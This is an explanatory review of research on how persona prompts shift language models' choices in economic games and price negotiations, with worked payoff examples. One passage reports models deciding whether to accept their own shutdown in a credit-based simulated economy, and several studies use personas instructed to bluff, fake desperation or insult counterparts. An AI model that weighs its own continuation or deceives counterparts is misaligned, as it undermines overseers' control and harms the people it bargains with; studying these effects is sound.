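# How Persona and Identity Prompts Change the Way Language Models Bargain and Cooperate

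## How economic games and persona prompts work

Economists use small games with money at stake to study how people share, bargain and cooperate. Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games, partly because companies have begun to let these models buy and negotiate on people's behalf. A model's choices depend on the text it receives before a game, and text about who the model is supposed to be can change them a great deal.

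In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, divide 100 monetary units between itself and an anonymous recipient. They changed a single word of the prompt to describe the model as either a generous or a selfish decision-maker. The model gave away 49.1% on average when described as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish. When the prompt assigned no character, it gave 46.4%. People in the same game give about 28%, so even the "selfish" Llama was not far below the human average.

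That one word is a very short **persona**, which is text, or sometimes an image, that tells a model who it is. Longer personas supply a character, a job, a personality or a demographic identity. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty personas, each with a name, an age and a short history, for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*. One of them, Pedro Silva, 28, is charming but always after profit. Another, Lúcia Fernandes, 45, still trusts people although clients have cheated her.

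Personas often sit in the **system prompt**, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which the people talking to it usually don't see. The **deployer** is the company or person who configures the model and puts it to use. A model acting as an agent may bargain on behalf of someone else, its **principal**, and the person or agent on the other side is the **counterpart**. The deployer and principal are the same party when a firm sets up its own purchasing agent, but they are different parties when a shopper relies on an assistant that a retailer configured.

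### Five games and what they measure

In the **dictator game**, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. The recipient cannot reject the split or repay a gift, so the giver has no strategic reason to share, and researchers treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests for AI models, uses $100.

The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Offers therefore reflect both generosity and the wish to avoid rejection, while the lowest offer a responder will accept shows how much that player would give up to punish unfairness. Human proposers offer 40% on average, according to benchmarks that Affonso (2026) collected for *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a comparison of 25 models across 38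 games.

In the **trust game**, a sender passes some money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. People send about half of what they have and return about 37% of the tripled amount, so senders get back roughly 1.11 for each unit they send, a small profit.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The game measures players' willingness to cooperate when defecting would earn them more. In single-round experiments, people cooperate about 37% of the time.

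The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Each player chooses how many tokens to keep and puts the rest into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The version in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has ten players and a multiplier of 5, so each token contributed returns 5 tokens to the group but only 0.5 to its contributor. A player therefore earns the most by keeping everything while the others contribute. Economists call both this game and the prisoner's dilemma **social dilemmas** because each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

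Game theorists judge such choices against the **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, and in the public goods game, it is for everyone to contribute nothing. If players are purely self-interested, the standard prediction for the ultimatum game is that the proposer makes a tiny offer and the responder accepts it. For the trust game, it is that the first player sends nothing. People routinely depart from all of these predictions, and so do many models.

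The word "only" in that definition matters more for machines than for people. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that two agents may run on the same underlying model. If their decisions tend to match, an agent that switches to defection has reason to expect its counterpart to switch too, which weakens the usual case for defecting.

### A worked example

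Most prisoner's dilemma experiments use some version of the payoffs below, with the agent's points first and the counterpart's second. Leon and colleagues use these exact numbers and call the two moves "split" and "steal".

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates and q the probability that the counterpart does, and suppose that the two choose independently. Each expected payoff is then the sum of the four cells, weighted by how often each occurs:

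Agent: 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q)

Counterpart: 3pq + 5p(1 − q) + 0·(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q)

If a counterpart cooperates 80% of the time and a persona cuts the agent's own cooperation from 90% to 30%, the agent's expected payoff rises from 2.58 points a round (2.16 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.02) to 3.66 (0.72 + 0 + 2.80 + 0.14). The counterpart's expected payoff falls from 3.08 to 1.16.

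So the agent gains 1.08 points and the counterpart loses 1.92. The pair's combined earnings fall from 5.66 to 4.82, which means 0.84 points of the counterpart's loss go to neither player. A deployer who looked only at the agent's score would see a 42% improvement.

The example holds q fixed, which suits a single game better than repeated play. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after a defection, so the gain from a harsher persona would not last long against such an opponent. The gain also disappears if both sides adopt the persona. Each agent's expected score falls from 2.89 points when both cooperate 90% of the time to 1.81 when both cooperate 30% of the time.

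### What it takes to establish a persona effect

A **persona effect** is the difference in behaviour or outcome between a persona condition and the **baseline condition**, in which the same model plays the same game with no persona text. Researchers also use the term for the difference between two personas. The outcome can be the share given, the rate of cooperation or, in haggling, the agreed price relative to each side's target.

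The baseline shows that most of the 27-point gap between Llama's two personas came from the selfish one. Relative to the baseline, the selfish persona lowered giving by 24.3 points, while the generous persona raised it by only 2.7. Llama already gave nearly half by default, which left little room for an increase.

Without a baseline, researchers can even mistake the direction of a prompt's effect. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of test positions from the board game Ludo, includes positions where a player can either capture a piece or move to safety. An instruction to "play safely" raised the capture rate of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from 66% to 88%. An experimenter who saw only the 88% might have concluded that the instruction was too weak to prevent most captures, when it had increased them.

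A clean baseline can be hard to build. The "default" system prompt in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) begins "You are a competitive game player", which is already a minimal persona. Extra text can also change a model's choices regardless of what the text means. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports one game in which every persona tested reversed the model's choice, but the study did not test meaningless text of the same length, so it could not establish whether the personas' content was responsible. A stricter design would include that filler text as a second control.

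Results also vary by chance. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next. If a model's true cooperation rate is 50%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An apparent persona effect of 20 points from ten runs per condition may therefore be due to chance alone. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 5 points. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used 100 runs for each model and game.

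More runs do not remove the effect of wording, though. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, wrote one strategic persona in two ways. The prose version began "You are a strategic participant" and described a player who maximises long-term payoff and studies opponents for exploitable patterns. The other version made the same points in a bulleted list. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted one, and the average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower with the bullets. With 30 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in cooperation was 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

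The two texts differ slightly in wording (the list drops "You are"), which may explain some of the gap. The usual practice of testing only one phrasing is still hard to justify. A deployer would regard the two versions as the same instruction, but a researcher who tested only one would have reported either a highly cooperative strategist or a ruthless one, depending on the version.

The shift was also larger when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, where each copy's defections gave the other a reason to defect. The change of format moved cooperation by 75 points in those games, compared with an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move.

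Results from one model cannot be assumed to hold for another. Across the three formats that Ye and colleagues tried, cooperation varied by up to 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Baseline cooperation also varies, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's data, and a persona cannot much reduce cooperation in a model that almost never cooperates without one.

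The direction of an effect seems to carry over between models better than its size. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models produce aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and the aggressive ones cooperated less in every model. But against cooperative opponents, the aggressive strategies' cooperation rate was 2.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 30% for Claude 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) also found a consistent direction, with a higher altruism setting increasing giving in the dictator, trust and public goods games in all five models it covered.

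### Whose identity it is

The cases so far mostly concern an identity that the agent itself adopts. An identity can also belong to the agent's principal, or the prompt can attribute one to the counterpart. "A 60-year-old nurse" might be the role an agent plays, the client it represents or the person it is trying to sell a car to, and these arrangements raise different problems.

When the identity belongs to the principal, the agent has to turn someone else's priorities into moves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 profiles, worded as a user might word them, and compared them with a control without a profile. The profiles put different weights on the agent's own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Three open models broadly followed them, but the weight given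 to each priority varied with the model and the game. Principals may also influence a deal without an explicit label. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially between principals after people had handed the bargaining over to agents.

A prompt can give the counterpart an identity without changing the agent's own role. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 61.9% of the time with counterparts who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. That could be prudence, since reputation is evidence about what a counterpart will do. In Kundu and colleagues, six of nine models always defected in the prisoner's dilemma at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated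 at 100%, which could have a similar explanation.

How a prompt describes the other player can change a model's choices in ways that prudence does not explain. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed models in a simulated economy where each instance had to earn credits to keep running. They told GPT Sol 5.6 that the other instance was either its "continuation" or its "fork", but described both as a copy with the whole conversation so far. The model often agreed to be shut down if a "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every counterpart, but was more willing to let one shut down when told that the counterpart spent its spare credits on video games.

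### What is in dispute

If a bulleted list can move cooperation by 75 points, a model may have no stable bargaining character beyond the one its latest prompt supplied. Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models have "very sticky behavioral dispositions", though they expect later models to have them.

Persona prompts also raise a question of fairness. A counterpart does not choose the persona on the other side, and a principal may not know that a name or job title in the prompt affects the deal. Researchers have to compare outcomes to tell whether such details systematically leave some people with worse terms, because a model can change its tone without changing its price.

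The remaining question is whether deployers can tune agents without anyone noticing. In the worked example, the persona lowers the counterpart's payoff by 1.92 points a round, and the counterpart sees only the moves. A single defection would not prove that the agent has a persona, because the agent also defects one time in ten without it.

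## Altruistic and selfish characters in games with fixed payoffs

A deployer who wants a kinder or tougher agent can give it a motive in one sentence, for example by calling it a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. Games with fixed payoffs make the effect of that sentence easy to see, because the agent cannot haggle or propose new terms, so the persona can only affect which moves it picks.

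### Five characters in GPT-3.5

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) ran a large early test on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They wrote three descriptions each for altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive characters. The control group consisted of a helpful assistant, a participant in a psychology experiment and a blank description. Each character played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the dilemma, a player earned $7 for defecting against a cooperator, $5 for mutual cooperation, $3 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

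The study also varied features that should be irrelevant, such as capital letters, the order of the options and whether colours or numbers labelled the moves. This produced 450 simulated participants and 32,400 prisoner's dilemma games.

| Character | One of its descriptions | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Selfless philanthropist | 44% | 67% |
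| Cooperative | Diplomatic negotiator | 38% | 62% |
| Control | Helpful assistant | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | Cunning strategist | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | Ruthless equities trader | 3% | 34% |

The characters ranked in the same order in both games, but the baseline determined which ones could change behavior the most. In the dictator game, where the control gave little, the altruistic characters raised giving by 26 points and the competitive ones lowered it by 15. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the control already cooperated more than half the time, the altruistic characters raised cooperation by 11 points and the competitive ones lowered it by 22.

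In the dictator game, Phelps and Russell told every character, including the philanthropist, that the goal was to earn money for itself. They kept this instruction constant so that only the character would vary, but it contradicted the philanthropist's persona and reinforced the trader's. The experiment may therefore understate how much a generous character gives under neutral rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model refused to play or gave an unusable answer in about 10% of games. The control group lost 15% of its games this way and the cooperative group 4%, which could bias the averages slightly.

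Phelps and Russell made ten predictions, and three clearly held. Cooperative and altruistic characters cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, and cooperative characters responded to partners who opened with cooperation. Cooperation was also higher in the repeated game than in the dictator game, although the comparison is loose because giving money away differs from cooperating for mutual gain. Four predictions held in part. For example, altruistic characters did not give significantly more than cooperative ones in the dictator game. Three failed, including the prediction that selfish characters would barely cooperate with anyone.

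Another failure concerned the partner's strategy. Each character met four scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played **tit-for-tat**, copying the other player's last move. One of the tit-for-tat partners opened with cooperation and the other with defection.

A tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection repays any cooperative move in the next round, while a partner who always defects never does. Phelps and Russell therefore expected their cooperative characters to cooperate more with the tit-for-tat partner. Their results show no significant difference for these or any other characters in any version of GPT-3.5. Most characters did cooperate more with partners who opened by cooperating than with partners who opened by defecting.

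The newest of the three versions, from November 2023, played some characters more literally than the older versions did. Its altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, even the one that always defected. Its selfish characters did not respond to the partner's behaviour, whereas those in the older versions cooperated more with partners who cooperated. Phelps and Russell think extra training on human feedback may be responsible. They also describe an earlier experiment by the economist John Horton, in which descriptions such as "You only care about your own payoff" changed the choices of newer versions of GPT-3 but not of older ones.

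### One-word characters in two languages

The next generation of models acted even more selfishly when given selfish characters. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested every combination of a one-word personality ("cooperative" or "selfish"), three models and two languages. In their public goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute or keep 10 tokens in each of ten rounds. Selfish agents' contribution rate was about 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1% for Mistral Large and zero for GPT-4o, in both English and Vietnamese.

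Cooperative agents were much less uniform. They contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the widest gap, and Mistral Large had almost none. Some agents kept contributing late into the game after others in the same group had stopped.

The prompt likely explains the difference between the two personalities. Huynh and colleagues told every agent to maximise its personal payoff, much as Phelps and Russell had done. Contributing reduces a player's own payoff less when the multiplier is higher. A player who puts in 10 tokens gets 3.67 back with a multiplier of 1.1 and 9.67 back with a multiplier of 2.9. In the second case, the player loses only a third of a token, and each of the other two players gains 9.67. A "selfish" personality fits the stated goal at every multiplier, but a "cooperative" one conflicts with it, which leaves more room for the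 language and the model's own habits to affect the outcome.

The same team also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the scores were penalties to keep low. In Vietnamese, pairs of cooperative GPT-4o agents mostly defected, and so did pairs of cooperative Mistral agents. Language therefore affected Mistral in this game, although it had not in the public goods game. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small and Mistral defected more when they were large, even though multiplying every penalty by the same number should not matter strategically. Claude, in Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, seems to have misread the task and tried to collect penalties. A researcher who looked only at its moves might have attributed them to a hostile character.

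The samples are small, and averages in the public goods game are based on six to ten runs. Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's 2% as a sign that its training partly counteracts selfish instructions, but a difference of one or two points from the other models over eight runs is too little to support that.

### Twenty personas in Split or Steal

Selfish characters do not always bring cooperation close to zero. In the Split or Steal study, Leon and colleagues gave their twenty personas to four small open models: Ministral 3 (3B), Phi-4 (14B), Gemma 3 (12B) and Gemma 4 (E4B). The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which had instructions about how to talk but none about how to play. The players exchanged messages in European Portuguese before each move, but the payoffs were fixed. Across 160 sessions of 15 rounds, both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer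 than 11%.

Leon and colleagues sorted the personas into five groups:

- The five **prosocial** personas (trusting or generous people) and the three **principled** ones (people defined by duty or discipline) cooperated most consistently.
- The five **reactive** personas, whose stories involve anxiety, betrayal or debt, mostly cooperated too, with somewhat more conflict.
- The five **self-interested** personas stole more often, and their sessions had more rounds in which both sides stole.
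- The two **analytical** personas had the lowest rate of mutual cooperation, and along with the self-interested group they exploited the partner most.

The result for the analytical group is odd because neither persona in it has a selfish motive. One is a detached young woman who analyses before acting, and the other is a student who loves risk. With only two personas in the group, either one could be responsible for the result.

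The grouping of the personas is also somewhat questionable. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the personas on five personality dimensions, and the groups are based on those ratings. Marta Coelho, who trains to win and always wants to be ahead, is in the principled group because she is disciplined. João Ribeiro, who is in debt and thinks of himself first, is in the reactive group. Sorting by motive would probably have put both with the self-interested personas, which might have changed the differences between groups.

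The choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. In most sessions, Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round. The two Gemma models varied more, and often retaliated after the partner stole. The differences between persona groups must therefore come largely from the Gemma models. The researchers ran only one session for each of the 160 combinations of twenty personas, four models and two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is).

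Leon and colleagues report no condition without a persona, so it is unclear how much of the 74% is due to the personas. Much of it may be the models' default behavior. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, the study of aggressive and cooperative strategies, found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts. The partner's friendly messages may also have contributed, since they gave agents little provocation. Ministral agents often announced their move at the end of their message, which let the partner anticipate it.

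### A motive or an instruction about moves

Pedro Silva, the car salesman in Split or Steal, always has his own financial interest in mind, but his description leaves open whether stealing is the best way to serve it. The word "selfish" in a public goods game leaves much less doubt about which move to make. This suggests that a persona could work in two ways. It might supply a **motive**, so that the agent gives more weight to its own payoff and then works out which moves serve it. Or it might act as an **instruction about moves**, so that the agent treats "selfish" as meaning "defect".

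The difference matters to a deployer because an agent with a selfish motive would cooperate whenever cooperation benefited it, while an agent following an instruction to defect would miss profitable deals. Many experiments cannot distinguish the two. In the dictator game of Zhang and colleagues, the word "generous" describes a motive but also nearly tells the model what to choose. A useful test needs a game in which the obvious "selfish" move goes against the player's self-interest.

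A selfish agent that understood its opponent would cooperate in most rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs from the worked example (5, 3, 1 and 0), an agent that defects in all ten rounds earns 5 points in the first and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32.

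Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, tested this pairing with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model played 100 ten-round games against each of five scripted opponents. The researchers set one personality trait at a time to its minimum or maximum, and only agreeableness had a large effect in all three models. They described minimum agreeableness as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational".

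With that text, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone, so against tit-for-tat they earned 14 points out of a possible 32, even though the goal stated in the rules was to collect as many points as possible over the long run. GPT-5 had done better without a persona, when it tended to cooperate in the early rounds and defect in the last, which is close to the best plan. Affonso shows Gemini 3 Pro doing the same, also with no persona. So a persona that stressed self-interest lowered GPT-5's own score. Trying to outscore the opponent would not explain constant defection either, because both it and the best plan finish 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat.

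This looks like an instruction about moves, but the agent could also reasonably have chosen to defect on strategic grounds. It did not know which opponent it faced, and a sceptical character might expect that opponent to defect. Constant defection is also the textbook equilibrium when two purely selfish players know how many rounds remain. Both should defect in the last round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. GPT-5 could in principle have reasoned this way, but Sakai and colleagues ran it at its minimal reasoning setting, which makes such a long chain of reasoning less likely than a simple association between "self-interest" and "defect".

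Maximum agreeableness made GPT-5 cooperate more with every type of opponent, but the increase with constant defectors and random players was smaller than in GPT-4o. Those opponents exploited GPT-4o, which earned its lowest average payoff of any personality condition. GPT-5's agreeable persona thus behaved somewhat more like a motive, which the agent balanced against the other player's behavior.

Word matching may also have inflated the effect in this study. The agreeable text included the phrase "highly cooperative", and one of the two moves was called "Cooperate", so a model could have matched the words without considering anyone's welfare. Word matching can't explain all such effects, because Phelps and Russell labelled their moves with colours and numbers and still got large effects from GPT-3.5.

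### When the description mentions the payoffs

A more direct test is to compare an abstract description of a character with one that spells out how the character would view the payoffs. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) did this in *When artificial minds negotiate*, using an ultimatum game over €40. The proposer chose between an even split and keeping €32. The responder always faced the €32/€8 division and could take the €8 or leave both players with nothing. The researchers wrote five descriptions, from fair-minded to ruthless, and gave them to 17 open models.

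Proposers followed the descriptions closely, with the share of even splits falling from 91% for the most fair-minded character to 17% for the most ruthless. Responders' acceptance rate rose from 69% to 92% in the middle of the scale, then fell to 75%. Yet the reasons responders gave did change in step with the descriptions, from the language of fairness to the language of gain. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models complied in words without a matching change in motivation.

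The responder data don't fully support that conclusion. A selfish responder should accept, because €8 is better than nothing. A purely altruistic responder should accept too, because rejecting destroys €40. A character who wants to punish unfairness, however, has a reason to refuse. High acceptance across much of the scale is therefore compatible with real differences in motive. The dip at the ruthless end might even reflect spite, since that description mentions taking satisfaction in other people's suffering, and a spiteful responder could give up €8 to cost the proposer €32.

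The rewritten descriptions, which Ferraz and colleagues used for five of the models, are better evidence because they tied each character to the choice at hand. They said that the ruthless responder saw rejection as irrational because it paid nothing, and that the fair-minded one felt compelled to respond to greed even at a cost. With these descriptions, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. Among proposers, the correlation between selfishness and fair offers changed much less, from −0.57 to −0.70.

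An abstract trait was apparently enough to change the models' choices when one option was plainly the selfish one. When the link between trait and choice was less obvious, the models responded in the expected direction only after the text had practically spelled out the move. This favours the instruction explanation, though the researchers also added a line to the game itself reminding responders that this was their only chance to punish greed.

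Ferraz and colleagues repeated the original version on a smaller scale with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. As proposers, both models always offered an even split at the two most fair-minded levels and never did at the other three. The middle level describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others, so a user might have expected it to produce a mixture of offers. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer, whatever character it was given. A small change in the description can therefore move these models from always proposing an even split to never proposing one. This sharp switch does not settle the question of motive, since an agent whose selfishness increased gradually could also switch at some threshold when it has only two options.

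### Strategies written in advance

Putting the same motive in a bulleted list changed GPT-5.2's behavior much more than DeepSeek-V3.2's. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that personas do more than supply a motive.

The best evidence for motives comes from an experiment in which the models had to plan. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model write a complete strategy in words and then turn it into computer code, rather than choose one move at a time. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small versions of recent systems. Each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies per game, and the researchers used four synonyms for each attitude so that the results would not depend on a single word.

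One of their games involves a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows if players harvest with restraint. With four players and a starting stock of 16, if everyone harvests with restraint, each player earns 2 points a round for all 20 rounds. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, each gets 4 points and the forest never recovers. A selfish player can still gain by taking more than the others, but it has a strong interest in keeping the forest alive. In the public goods game, by contrast, a round of free-riding does no lasting damage to the pool.

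For Claude and Gemini, the gap between selfish and collective strategies was markedly smaller in the forest game than in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues report no comparable drop for GPT-5.4 Mini. The smaller gap is consistent with Claude and Gemini treating "selfish" as a motive and choosing moves based on the payoffs, since a mere instruction to defect should produce about the same gap in both games. The evidence is not conclusive, because the gap is measured relative to the variety within each set of strategies, so greater variety could also shrink it.

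The task format may explain why this experiment's results are the opposite of those with GPT-4o and GPT-5. A model that must write out a plan can work through the consequences of selfishness before it chooses, while one that must answer in a single word can go directly from "selfish" to "defect". The obvious next test would be to compare the two formats with the same persona, model and game, which no study here has done.

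Selfish instructions still did harm when the agents planned ahead. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. When the agents played in larger groups, the selfish attitude came to dominate and the population settled at low total earnings.

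## Character instructions in price negotiation

Agents that haggle over a price have more ways to act in character than agents that choose between cooperation and defection. A buyer can open low, concede slowly, claim to have little money, threaten to go elsewhere or refuse a price it could afford. A tough buyer may get a lower price or lose the deal, and researchers who compare only agreed prices will miss the lost deals.

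### From the opening offer to the deal

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which models bargain with each other. In its price game, a seller has an object that cost 40 units of play money to make, and a buyer is willing to pay up to 60. Each knows only its own figure. The seller speaks first, and they have ten turns to agree. Any price between 40 and 60 benefits both.

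*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game and includes a negotiation in which both sides had a persona. The seller was a performer who exaggerates its neediness, and the buyer was a "cutthroat negotiator".

The seller opened at 80, twice its cost, and said it was struggling financially. It had reasoned privately that a high first price would make later cuts look like large concessions. The buyer dismissed this claim of hardship as a tactic and offered 40.

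A persona that changes the opening offer can change the final price because models **anchor**, or stay close to the first number offered. In 100 games between GPT-4 agents, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first price and the final one. Anchoring may not explain all of this correlation, because they drew the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40, and a seller with higher costs has reason both to open higher and to hold out for more.

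When making concessions, the GPT-4 agents tended to propose a price near the midpoint of the last two offers. If a seller opens 20 units higher against a buyer who does this, the buyer's next offer rises by about 10. A persona can also set the pace of concessions directly, for example by telling the agent to concede slowly.

The cutthroat buyer raised its offer to 48 and threatened to go to another seller. The needy seller believed the threat. A persona's effect is riskiest at this step, because an agent playing a tough character may bluff about leaving or may actually leave.

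In the last step, the seller begged for 2 more units and asked for 50. The buyer, whose limit was 60, accepted because it reasoned that the seller might walk away if it pushed any harder. The final price was still exactly halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit.

A persona given as an image, such as a portrait of a stern or smiling negotiator, could affect any of these steps, and someone who checked only the prompt's text would miss it.

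### Putting prices on one scale

Researchers who want to average the price of a phone with the price of a car need a common scale. The **normalised price** places each price relative to what the two sides hoped for:

z = (price − buyer target) / (seller target − buyer target)

Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $200 for a bicycle, the seller hopes to get $300, and they agree on $240. Then z = (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4. The buyer has given up 40% of the distance between the targets and kept the other 60%, which is 1 − z. If a car sells for $12,000 and the targets were $10,000 and $15,000, z is also 0.4. If the price falls outside the two targets, z is below 0 or above 1.

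A limit is the worst price a party will accept, and a target is the price it hopes for. The 40 and 60 in NegotiationArena are limits, and they leave 20 units of room for a deal. Targets usually leave no room, because the buyer hopes to pay less than the seller hopes to get. In that case, a buyer and seller who both refuse to go past their targets cannot agree.

### Cunning and desperate agents

Bianchi and colleagues also wrote two of the best-known negotiating personas. They instructed the "cunning" agent to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent, and the "desperate" agent to fake desperation and beg. They added one persona at a time to the system prompt of a GPT-4 agent, which then played 80 games of each type against a GPT-4 agent without a persona.

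The results were most striking in an ultimatum game over $100 that allowed several rounds of counteroffers. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half. With the cunning persona, it won 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff barely changed, at about $49, because some games ended without an agreement and both players got nothing. Those games count as ties, which Bianchi and colleagues left out of the win rate. Pretending to be desperate worked better and could raise an agent's payoff by 20%.

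Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to six personas and a control with no assigned personality. They ran 1,737 price negotiations among six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below.

| Persona | Win rate as seller | Average price as seller | Win rate as buyer | Average price as buyer |
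|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| Control | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

Competitive and cunning agents did best as both buyers and sellers. They did especially well when selling to altruistic or cooperative buyers, and prices dropped sharply when an aggressive buyer met a generous seller.

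The seller's persona mattered about twice as much as the buyer's. Average prices differed by 12 units between altruistic and competitive sellers, but by only 6 between the most and least generous buyers. This may be because the seller names the first price, which anchors the negotiation. The choice of model mattered even more. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold for an average of 40.1, nearly at cost, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55.1.

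Pleading helped buyers, who paid about 4 units less than the control group, but it did not raise the average price sellers got. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. In the printed negotiation, the desperate seller was told to beg in order to lower the amount "you have to spend", which makes sense only for a buyer. If every desperate seller received that line, the comparison between buyers and sellers is unfair.

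The competitive agents seem to have lost few deals by being tough. The table does not give an agreement rate, because Jeon and colleagues counted both a failed negotiation and a price of exactly 50 as a draw. But these agents drew only 4% of their games, so at most 4% ended without a deal.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

A much larger test led to nearly the opposite conclusion about ruthless agents. In February 2025, MIT researchers invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for AI negotiators. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

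All of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so that they differed only in their prompts. The organisers began each prompt by telling the model to forget anything it had learned about negotiation and to base its behaviour on the entrant's advice. Every agent faced every other agent. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract.

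Entrants could write whatever prompts they liked, and the organisers measured the character of each prompt afterwards. GPT-4.5 scored each one from 0 to 100 on **warmth** (friendliness and empathy) and separately on **dominance** (assertiveness and firmness), so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores mostly matched the model's.

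Warmer agents closed more deals in all four exercises, but in three of them they gained less per deal. The organisers measured an agent's gain as the difference between the agreed price and what it could have got elsewhere. In the used-table exercise, their estimates imply that an agent with 50 more points of warmth gained about $6 less in each deal it closed, but about $6 more on average when failed negotiations are counted as a gain of zero.

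The rental contract had several terms to trade off, and the organisers scored it in points. A 50-point increase in warmth was associated with about 90 fewer contract points per completed deal but about 226 more overall. The chair negotiation was the only one in which the loss per deal was too small to distinguish from chance.

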